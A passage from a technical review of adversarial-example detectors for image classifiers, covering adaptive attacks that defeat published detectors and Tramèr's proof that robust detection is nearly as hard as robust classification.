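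Yu and colleagues reported that, in the worst case, their full detector caught 49% of attacks on ImageNet at a 20% false-positive rate, while earlier detectors caught 0%. Even if these figures are accurate, the defense is weak, since it misses about half the attacks and rejects one in five clean images. It would still have been a notable result against an attacker with perfect knowledge.

Their strongest attack added up four loss terms, one for the wrong label, one for the noise test and two for the step counts. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could lower all four at once. They also found that the attack's code used raw gradients rather than their signs, and that the detector used the same routine to count steps. Gradients are tiny when a classifier is confident, so a confident image could need many steps even with a boundary close by. This made the step count a poor measure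 of distance, and they thought the detector would probably have worked better with the standard method.

They replaced the four-part loss with a search along a line:

1. Run ordinary projected gradient descent for 100 steps to get a high-confidence adversarial image x′.
2. Consider the mixtures αx′ + (1 − α)x, which run from the original image at α = 0 to x′ at α = 1.
3. Find a mixture that passes both tests by repeatedly halving the interval. If the current mixture resists noise but is too far from the boundary, move toward the original. If it is close enough but sensitive to noise, move toward x′.
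4. If a mixture fails both tests, start again with a new x′.

This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no attacks detected on either. The trade-off does exist along the line, because x′ is too far from the boundary and the crossing point is too close. But the thresholds have to be loose enough to accept most clean images, which usually left a stretch between those points where an adversarial image passed both tests. Finding that stretch did not require the detector's gradient.

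### Disturbing the boundary

The sensitivity inconsistency detector, which Tian and colleagues published in 2021, shifts the decision boundary instead of changing the input. They conjectured that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary, where a slight shift would change their label, and that clean images lie away from those parts. To shift the boundary, they trained a second network with the same structure as the first, plus an initial layer that applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine detail. The detector computes the difference between the two networks' predictions for each class i, fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x), and flags the image if the differences are too large.

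The designers reported an AUC of at least 0.95 against every attack they tried. By their evaluation, an attacker limited to an L∞ change of 0.01 would succeed at most 9% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. Bryniarski and colleagues obtained the code and trained models from the designers and attacked the system with orthogonal gradient descent. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label chosen at random beforehand and the detector did not flag the image. By this strict definition, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time, and 100% of the time when the limit was raised to 0.031, close to the usual 8/255.

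Even if the threshold were lowered until the detector flagged half of all clean images, 76.6% of the attacks with the smaller budget would still succeed. The second network is also differentiable and, unlike dropout, is the same on every run, so the attacker only has to make two known networks output the same wrong label.

### A noise test for medical scans

Researchers still propose detectors of this kind. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies one to chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. The classifiers output a single number between 0 and 1 for the presence of disease. The detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to an image, measures how far the output moves, and flags the image if the shift exceeds twice the standard deviation of the shifts on clean images.

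Averaged over three networks, three datasets and four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of altered scans and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for the fast gradient sign method on retinal photographs. Adding noise to an attacked scan almost always restored its original label, which Roth and colleagues did not find on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because these classifiers have only two classes, so a scan that loses its wrong label must get the right one.

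Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that noise of this size barely changes the scan but overwhelms the much fainter adversarial pattern. On a standard index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, the noisy scan scored 0.837 against the original scan, and the noisy pattern scored 0.137 against the original pattern. That comparison doesn't explain why noise weakens the attack, because the adversarial pattern is still in the image after noise is added, and a linear classifier would respond to it just as strongly as before. Noise weakens the attack only if the wrong label is confined to a narrow region around the attacked scan, and the width of that region depends on the attack.

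The 94.8% figure comes from four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, two iterative versions of it, and DeepFool, which searches for the shortest path across the decision boundary. In their standard form, none of them is designed to keep the wrong label in place when noise is added. The statistic is essentially the first of Yu and colleagues' two criteria, and their own attack on ImageNet had overcome that criterion within about 100 steps.

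## Detectors trained on examples of attacks

A designer can also train a neural network and use its output as the detection statistic. The designer attacks a set of clean images, labels the originals "clean" and the altered copies "adversarial", and trains the network to tell them apart.

In principle, training a detector on examples of attacks removes the need to guess what distinguishes adversarial inputs from clean ones. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of clean inputs, with density p, and adversarial inputs, with density q. An input x from this set is adversarial with probability q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so the odds are q(x)/p(x). A network that learned these odds perfectly would compute the likelihood ratio, and no test separates the two distributions better. But q describes only the attacks in the training set, so this guarantee does not extend to other attacks.

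Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, measured how much the choice of training attack matters for a detector that learns from pixel statistics. When they trained and tested it on Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 94% of a roughly even mix of clean and attacked images. When they trained it on the fast gradient sign method instead, its accuracy on Carlini-Wagner attacks fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. It still scored 92% to 94% on two iterative attacks closely related to the fast gradient sign method.

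### Three designs from 2017

Grosse and colleagues built the detector into the classifier:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with N classes.
2. Make an adversarial version of every training image.
3. Label all of these versions as class N + 1, "adversarial".
4. Train a new classifier on the combined set.

Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to sort images into clean and adversarial, without changing the classifier. Metzen and colleagues also trained a separate network, but gave it the outputs of the classifier's inner layers instead of the image.

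Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three. On MNIST, Grosse's and Gong's designs caught nearly every image made by the fast gradient sign method and by another early attack that changes only a few pixels. After training on Carlini-Wagner attacks, they caught 98.5% and 98% of such attacks on new images, and Grosse's network correctly labelled half of the few it missed. Detectors trained on untargeted attacks also recognized targeted ones. The networks had therefore learned more than their particular training images. On CIFAR-10, where neither team had claimed success, the same designs had the 40% false-positive rate mentioned at the start.

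An informed attacker can defeat Grosse's network with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. The network treats "adversarial" as one more class, so the attacker picks one of the real classes as the target. This succeeded every time on MNIST and raised the average distortion only from 2.05 to 2.26. Against Gong's separate detector, Carlini and Wagner attacked the combined function with an extra class and also succeeded every time, with a distortion of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, distortion increased by less than 5%.

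Keeping the parameters secret made little difference. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the MNIST training data and the defender the other half. They then took images that fooled the attacker's copy of Grosse's network and tested them on the defender's copy. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, at an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for transferring an attack between two undefended networks.

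Metzen's detector was harder to train, and its results depended heavily on the settings. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against Carlini-Wagner images, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images. None of these attacks were designed to evade the detector. When the Carlini-Wagner attack was modified to do so, the average distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still invisible.

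### Three detectors re-tested in 2021

Later detectors relied on subtler evidence. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked three of them with orthogonal gradient descent, and also attacked two of those with selective descent.

Sperl and colleagues follow Metzen's approach in a method called dense layer analysis. It records the activity of the classifier's dense layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and trains a second network on this activity. They tested the method against five attacks.

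The steganalysis detector from Liu and colleagues is based on methods for finding messages hidden in pictures. It subtracts the value of the neighbouring pixel from each pixel and counts how often each possible pair of differences occurs in succession. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 101 and 103, a difference of −1 is followed by one of −2. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on one another, and an attack disturbs that dependence. Using differences from −3 to 3 and averaging within each of two groups of directions gives 98 numbers per image. A classifier learns to separate clean from adversarial images using these numbers.

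Shan and colleagues designed the honeypot defense to control what attacks look like. They plant a weakness in the classifier during training, so that a particular pattern pushes any image toward a particular label. On CIFAR-10, they used five sets of randomly chosen 3 × 3 squares for each label. A gradient attack should find the planted weakness before any natural one. The detector stores the average internal activity that each pattern causes and flags inputs that produce similar activity.

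The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label chosen beforehand and the detector did not flag the image. ε is the L∞ budget, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 5% except in the last column. The steganalysis re-test used only orthogonal descent because that detector is slow to run. For the other two detectors, the table lists the more successful of the two attacks.

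| Detector | Dataset | Designers' test, ε = 0.01 | Re-test, ε = 0.01 | Re-test, ε = 0.031 | Re-test, ε = 0.031, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The honeypot did attract attacks that weren't designed to avoid it. The detector had an AUC of 0.994 against the fast gradient sign method. But the planted pattern is only the easiest way to change the label. When the attack was also designed to lower the similarity to the stored activity, it changed the label in other ways within the same budget.

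Some attacks on dense layer analysis failed at the smaller budget. Orthogonal descent succeeded 37.4% of the time and selective descent 83%, so a team that tried only orthogonal descent would have greatly overestimated the detector. Both attacks always succeeded at the larger budget of 0.031.

The evidence is strongest for the honeypot and dense layer analysis, because Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the designers' own trained models and both teams of designers confirmed that the resulting images evaded detection. The steganalysis result is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector. They replaced its original classifier, which has no useful gradient, with a small neural network, and left out a more elaborate set of pixel statistics that the designers had proposed. The re-test therefore shows that an informed attack can evade a neural network that uses the simpler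 statistics, but it didn't test the complete original system.

### Do several detectors work better than one?

If each detector misses different attacks, a system that rejects an image when any detector flags it should miss fewer attacks than a single detector. It will also raise more false alarms, as Li and Li's chain of classifiers did.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this idea by combining the detectors of Gong and Metzen with Feinman and colleagues' density score on CIFAR-10. They used the highest of the three detector scores in the extra-class function, so an image passed only if all three detectors accepted it. The attack still worked. Its average distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but remained imperceptible.

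They also checked whether images made to evade one detector evaded the others:

| Images made to evade | Evaded Gong's | Evaded Metzen's | Evaded Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's density score | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Attacks transfer between detectors, which He and colleagues suggest is why combining detectors adds so little, but this is only part of the explanation. The highest transfer rates were against the density score, which hardly worked on CIFAR-10. The two trained detectors each caught about half of the images made to evade the other, so their errors differed. This difference helps against an attacker who knows about only one detector, but an attacker who knows about all of them can search for an image that passes every test, and such images existed close to the originals.

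He and colleagues found much the same with components that their designers had chosen to complement one another. Feature squeezing, from Xu and colleagues, compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on two simplified versions. One version has fewer colours, which removes faint changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes strong changes to a few. The designers reported 99.74% accuracy against two simple attacks. He and colleagues evaded the combination on every image they tried:

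| Defense | Average distortion, MNIST | Average distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with comparison of outputs | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Fooling the combination on MNIST took 23% more distortion than fooling the reduced-colour classifier alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less. An additional check should hardly make an attack easier, so the attack on the reduced-colour classifier alone had probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images also passed the comparison by a wider margin than the clean images, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225.

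### Retraining after every attack

A designer can also add successful attacks to the training set and retrain the detector. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with a small network that receives the classifier's logits for an image and its average logits for noisy copies of that image, the same quantities the logit-difference test uses. They designed both the detector and the attacks, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

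The network trained on Carlini-Wagner attacks caught at least 99% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, but at most 1.6% of attacks that copied the average logits of clean images. Hosseini and colleagues then trained a detector on the copying attack, and it caught 62.7% of those images, probably because logits that all approach the same class average are more regular than those of clean images. When they added the new detector's output to the attack's loss, detection fell to 1.7%.

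In each of 25 rounds, they attacked the current detector and trained it further on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 clean ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original copying attacks but only 2.9% of attacks that targeted it directly. Retraining had improved detection of the old attack but had not made a new one much harder.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiment doesn't prove such a general claim, since it used one small detector and relatively few images. But the result would be expected if an attacker can closely reproduce the logits of clean images, because no amount of training would then teach a detector to tell the two kinds of logits apart.

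### One adversarially trained detector per class

Asymmetrical adversarial training, from Yin and colleagues, gives each class its own detector, which should accept clean images of that class and reject altered images of any other. If hᵢ is the score of the detector for class i, σ converts a score to a probability, and an image x has the true label y, training aims to

- raise σ(h_y(x)) on the clean image, and
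- lower the largest value of σ(hᵢ(x + δ)) over all allowed changes δ, for every wrong class i.

The detectors therefore learn from attacks made against their current parameters throughout training. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The other version has no separate classifier. It picks the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if that score is low.

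In an independent re-test, Tramèr and colleagues cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for the version with a classifier and from 55% to 37% for the version without one. These results are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate. The designers had attacked the version without a classifier by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. That attack can make progress on its objective by raising all scores together, which leaves the chosen label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score above all the others and then increased it further, repeating this for each wrong class.

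Unlike most of the detectors above, this defense kept some resistance to attack. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would reduce the figures much further, because doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. As is common with robust networks, changing an image without limit to raise a detector's score also produced a recognizable picture of that detector's class. But 37% is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector. Tramèr and colleagues suggest one reason is that each class's detector is trained on only clean images of that class, so it doesn't learn to keep accepting them after an attack.

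### Near-perfect detection in 2024

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) reports far better results with a simpler design. Its method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate image network to output "clean" or "adversarial". After ordinary training on projected gradient descent attacks, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against that attack. Against orthogonal and selective descent, most had an AUC of 0.00, meaning they ranked almost every adversarial image as cleaner than the clean ones. The team then trained each detector for 20 more passes through the data, on new orthogonal descent attacks against its current parameters.

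Before this extra training, the two adaptive attacks succeeded on average 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. Afterwards, neither succeeded more than 6% of the time on any combination of network and dataset. The tests used CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and 50 classes of ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and a 5% false-positive rate. At 8/255, RADAR had a robust accuracy of 99.8%, whereas the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached about 75%.

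The designers ran these tests themselves, and several results suggest that the attacks were too weak. For example, attack success fell as the budget grew. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a competent attack would do at least as well with it. One possible cause of the drop is the step size of 0.03, about half the main budget, which makes it hard for the search to settle on a small change.

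Comparing informed and uninformed attacks supports the same conclusion. For one ImageNet network, an ordinary attack that ignored the detector lowered the system's accuracy from 70.2% to 61.1%. Orthogonal descent, which also targeted the detector, lowered it only to 68.6%. As in one of the *GeoDetect* tests, the adaptive attack missed adversarial inputs that the ordinary attack found.

Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps and remained high, which they interpret as resilience. The loss would also level off this way if the attack had lost a useful gradient. They didn't try matching the features of a clean image, or using a weighted sum of the two losses, which Yun and colleagues found stronger than orthogonal descent against their own detector.

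The robust accuracies that Lapid and colleagues list for the honeypot and dense layer analysis are exactly 100% minus the attack success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues had measured. Lapid and colleagues almost certainly took the figures from that paper, so their comparison with older detectors is not a second outside test of those detectors.

### Following an image through the layers

Karkar and colleagues' own detector looks at how a classifier moves an image from layer to layer. Many classifiers consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

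xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + rₘ(xₘ)

An adversarial image starts close to clean images of its true class but ends among images of another class, so some of the corrections the blocks make to it should be unusual. For every block, the detector records the correction's average squared size and its cosine similarity to a vector of ones. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns from these numbers to tell adversarial images from clean ones. Karkar and colleagues, who call this method the transport detector, also propose penalizing large corrections when training the classifier, so that clean images move no farther than necessary and unusual movements stand out.

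The detector caught nearly all successful attacks that ignored it. Its designers then tried two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, and both started from images that already fooled the classifier but not the detector:

- One attack only learned whether the detector flagged an image. It repeatedly queried the whole system and looked for a version that kept the wrong label and passed. This worked for 16.5% of images with an ordinary classifier and 6.8% with the penalized one.
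- The other attack knew which numbers the detector records. It first searched for values that the random forest would accept, then altered the image to produce them. This worked for 14% of images with the penalized classifier.

Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst, but that figure applies to the penalized classifier. With the ordinary classifier, the query attack reduces detection to about 82%.

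Neither attack could follow a gradient through the random forest, and the designers acknowledge that a method made for attacking decision trees would probably do better. An attacker could also train a small neural network to imitate the forest and use its gradient, since the recorded numbers are differentiable. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the classifier in the steganalysis detector in much the same way. The attacker could even ignore the forest and make an image's corrections match those of a clean image from the target class. The 85% figure therefore comes from two limited attacks that the designers ran themselves, and a stronger attack could lower it considerably.

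### A second network that checks the label

Designers are still developing trained detectors. *GraphRectify*, for example, adapts a detector trained for one classifier to work with another. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network to check the classifier's answer. This verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true label of images that fool the classifier. The detection statistic is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier answers "gibbon" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.03, the statistic is 0.97.

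To make a training image, the designers alter a clean image with label y to minimize

ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

where u is the altered image, r a wrong label, g the verifier and ℓ the usual classification loss. The first term makes the classifier answer r, and the second makes the verifier lose the true label. The last term, G, makes the classifier's inner activity resemble a stored "signature" of class r, which consists of up to 256 units that best distinguish real images of that class from attacks targeting it.

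The designers' adaptive tests gave weaker results than the 2024 paper. With a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, the verifier caught 39% of the projected gradient descent attacks that fooled the classifier on CIFAR-10, 42% on house numbers and 47% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. It caught almost the same percentages of two other L∞ attacks that the designers had not used in training.

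An attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 did much better, evading the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on house numbers, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Image size may explain much of this difference. Changing every pixel value in a 32 × 32 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of only 1.74, so the limit of 3.0 allows larger changes than the verifier saw in training. At STL-10's original size of 96 × 96, an image has nine times as many pixels, and the same change to every pixel value has an L2 length of 5.2, which is above the limit.

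Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors directly. One, much like Metzen's detector, was trained on the classifier's internal activity. It caught none of the attacks on any dataset at a 5% false-positive rate. This result adds independent evidence that this kind of detector fails unless its training includes attacks on the detector itself.

In other experiments, removing the attacks on the verifier from its training raised the evasion rate on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing only the signatures lowered the average evasion rate from 57% to 51%, so the signatures made detection slightly worse, although they improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images. The useful part of the system is therefore a network that learns to give attacked images their true label, as an ordinary classifier does in adversarial training. Like adversarial training, this lowers accuracy on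 clean images. The verifier labels 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks.

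## The proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

The verifier in the last example catches attacks largely because it can recover an altered image's true label. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection and correct classification are linked in general. Given a detector that withstands every attack at distance ε, anyone can build a classifier that withstands every attack at distance ε/2. The classifier may be too slow to use, but building it requires no further training data.

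Suppose one team reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and another reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier reached about 79% at 4/255, so reviewers would have doubted the new classifier. They would probably have accepted the detector more easily, because detection had no established baselines and many researchers thought it was the easier task. But Tramèr's theorem shows that the second team's detector could be turned into a classifier as robust as the first team's, though it might take much more computing time to run.

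### Risk with and without a reject option

Let f(x) be the system's output, which is either a label or ⊥, the symbol for a rejection. Let y be the true label and d the distance that defines the budget. The theorem uses three error rates:

- The risk is the share of clean inputs for which f(x) ≠ y. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error.
- The robust risk at ε, for a classifier that never rejects, is the share of inputs for which some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y.
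- The robust risk with detection at ε is the share of inputs for which f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}.

Robust accuracy with detection is one minus the last of these rates.

### Building a classifier from a detector

Suppose a detector has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. The theorem gives a classifier with risk at most α, and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂, which may be altered, as follows:

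1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If the detector rejects every input in that region, output a random label.

For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, ε is 4, and the clean input is 0, with true label A. The detector outputs A from −1 to 1, rejects all other inputs within 4 of 0, and outputs B above 4. If an attacker moves the input to 2, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches for an accepted input within 2 of it, from 0 to 4. The only accepted inputs in that range are between 0 and 1, so the classifier outputs A. If the attacker moves the input to 3, the search runs from 1 to 5 and may return B. The classifier is therefore reliable only up to a distance of 2, half the detector's distance.

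To prove the theorem, suppose the classifier gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean input x. There are three ways this can happen:

- The detector accepted x̂ and gave it a wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector isn't robust on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so again the detector isn't robust on x.
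- The search found no accepted input. But x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector must reject x, and rejecting a clean input is an error.

So the detector fails on every clean input where the classifier fails, and the classifier's robust risk is at most β. The classifier's ordinary risk is at most α because it outputs the detector's label on every clean input the detector accepts.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver who sees 110 knows that the message was corrupted, and can detect any one or two flipped bits this way. To correct the message, the receiver picks the nearest valid one, here 111, which is right only if a single bit flipped. In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid messages and an attack corresponds to noise.

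### Building a detector from a classifier

The converse starts with a classifier that has robust risk β at distance ε/2. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier labels differently. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise outputs the classifier's label for x̂. The detector's risk and its robust risk with detection at distance ε are both at most β.

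Suppose the detector accepts an x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x̂ and x. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier isn't robust on x.

Tramèr states the converse for any distance metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists for L2 and L∞, but not for every metric. For example, suppose the only inputs are the bits 0 and 1, which are at distance 1 and have different labels. A classifier can then be perfectly robust at distance ½, but no detector is robust at distance 1.

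The new detector also rejects many clean inputs, because it rejects any input too near a decision boundary. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison by Bunzel has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. If those figures are exact, the construction turns this classifier into a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255. Out of every 100 clean images, the detector would reject about 18 that the classifier labels correctly.

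### Training data and computing time

Both constructions take a trained network and change only what happens at test time, so they need no extra training data. Proofs that robust classification requires a certain amount of data, or lowers clean accuracy by a certain amount, therefore carry over to detection at twice the budget. (The paper applies this to one such proof and gives half the budget, but the theorem supports only twice the budget.) Proofs that a robust classifier takes too long to compute do not carry over, because the theorem allows the classifier to be slow.

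The search makes the classifier built from the detector slow. Each of the 3,072 numbers in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values within a search radius of 4/255, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. Gradient descent could be faster, but it might miss the images the detector accepts, and then the guarantee would no longer hold.

A slow classifier could be much more robust than any fast one, in which case an impressive detector would imply nothing surprising. Tramèr says nobody knows whether this is true, but gives reasons to doubt it. For one artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. Adversarial training also reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalizing to new images. Finally,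 the constructed classifier uses its unlimited computing power only at test time, which presumably helps less than using it during training would.

Later results partly support this view. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained the same network with different shares of computer-generated images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated. More data helped, although generating images also uses computing time before the test. In a separate comparison, a larger network and five times as much training raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 75.0%.

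There is less evidence that extra computing at test time helps. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of defenses that do extra work on each input. None of the defenses improved on ordinary robust classifiers under adaptive attack, and all of them required more computation. Gluch and colleagues prove that computing after the input arrives can give protection that no fixed model provides. But their proof concerns an artificial task built from cryptography, in which each question has many correct answers, so it doesn't show whether extra computing helps in image classification.

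### Checking published detectors

The theorem does not prove that any particular detector fails. But if a detector's reported results imply a classifier far more robust than the best known, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or the results are wrong. Tramèr thinks errors are more likely, because many of these detectors apply a simple statistical test to a network's features, and equally simple ideas have not produced robust classifiers. Tramèr also cites one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough may be wrong: the method would prove something much stronger, which the paper never discusses.

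Few detector papers report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from

robust risk with detection ≤ clean error + false-positive rate + share of attacks missed

This holds because every failure belongs to at least one of the three groups. Some images belong to more than one, so the true risk may be lower.

A 2021 detector from Raghuram and colleagues shows how the check works. Its classifier mislabels 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The detector flagged at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of the designers' own adaptive attacks, which had an L2 budget of 4. So at most 5 + 20 + 19 = 44 images in 100 fail, and robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. By the theorem, there is a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, but the best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10%.

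The same detector's results on MNIST are even less plausible. Its designers reported that it misses at most 5% of attacks with a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often turn the image into a real example of another class, which no detector can distinguish from a clean image.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. These are the results for nine of the detectors discussed in earlier sections:

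| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε, from the designers' results | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | At least 90% | 66% |
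| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |

The count of 12 includes some cases with narrow margins, such as 7% against 5%. Some of the classifier figures may also be low because few teams had trained classifiers to withstand such large changes. RobustBench, for example, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at an L2 budget of 0.5, while the 10% in the Raghuram case is for a budget of 2.

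Most of the detection rates come from fixed attacks, which Tramèr treats as an approximation of the worst case. Not every designer had claimed that their detector would hold up in the worst case. Ma and colleagues, for example, did not propose a defense, so the check doesn't refute their claims, but it does show how far a detection rate on known attacks can be from the worst case.

A detector can also pass the check and still fail, as the logit test from Roth and colleagues did.

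### The comparison with today's classifiers

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's comparison, so some of the implied results may no longer be surprising. The best results Bunzel lists from RobustBench are 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 87.28% for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, and 62.12% for ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 4/255. These figures are from 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The best networks from Wu and colleagues, published in 2025, reach 74.97% (L∞) and 86.06% (L2) on CIFAR-10 at the same budgets.

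The budgets don't match Tramèr's exactly, but robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The results of Lee and colleagues imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, which would have at least 81% at 8/255, still more than 75.28%. The same reasoning applies to Yin and colleagues, whose results imply 90% at an L2 budget of 0.85, and to Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose results imply 76% on ImageNet at 5/255. For the detectors from Raghuram and from Feinman, the implied L2 budgets are so much larger than 0.5 that the new figures don't settle the question.

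The check also casts doubt on RADAR, the detector from Lapid and colleagues whose adaptive tests looked too weak. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of moderate size mislabels about 7% of clean images. Adding RADAR's 5% false-positive rate and its attack success rate of at most 6% gives a total error of about 18% at most. RADAR's results at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier with at least 82% robust accuracy at 8/255, about seven points above the best on the leaderboard.

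Classifier robustness may also have a limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that current methods will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited computing power. In a small experiment, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fitted its original label. A detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier more accurate than people at 8/255.

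### Certified detectors

A certified classifier comes with a proof that its answer stays the same for every change within a given distance of an input, so no later attack can lower its certified accuracy. A detector that rejects every input for which the proof fails gives a fast, approximate version of the converse. It may reject more inputs than it needs to, since the proof can fail even when the classifier's answer is stable.

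Sheikholeslami and colleagues designed a certified detector, which guarantees that the system either labels every altered version of an image correctly or rejects it. Tramèr compared it with a certified classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2020) on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's L∞ budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

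The figures agree to within two percentage points, as expected if detection can handle changes about twice as large as classification can. Tramèr warns that the theorem means less for certified defenses, because unlimited computing time clearly helps with certification. Anyone with enough time could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every allowed image. The close match is therefore an observation about two particular systems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

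### When rejecting a small change counts as an error

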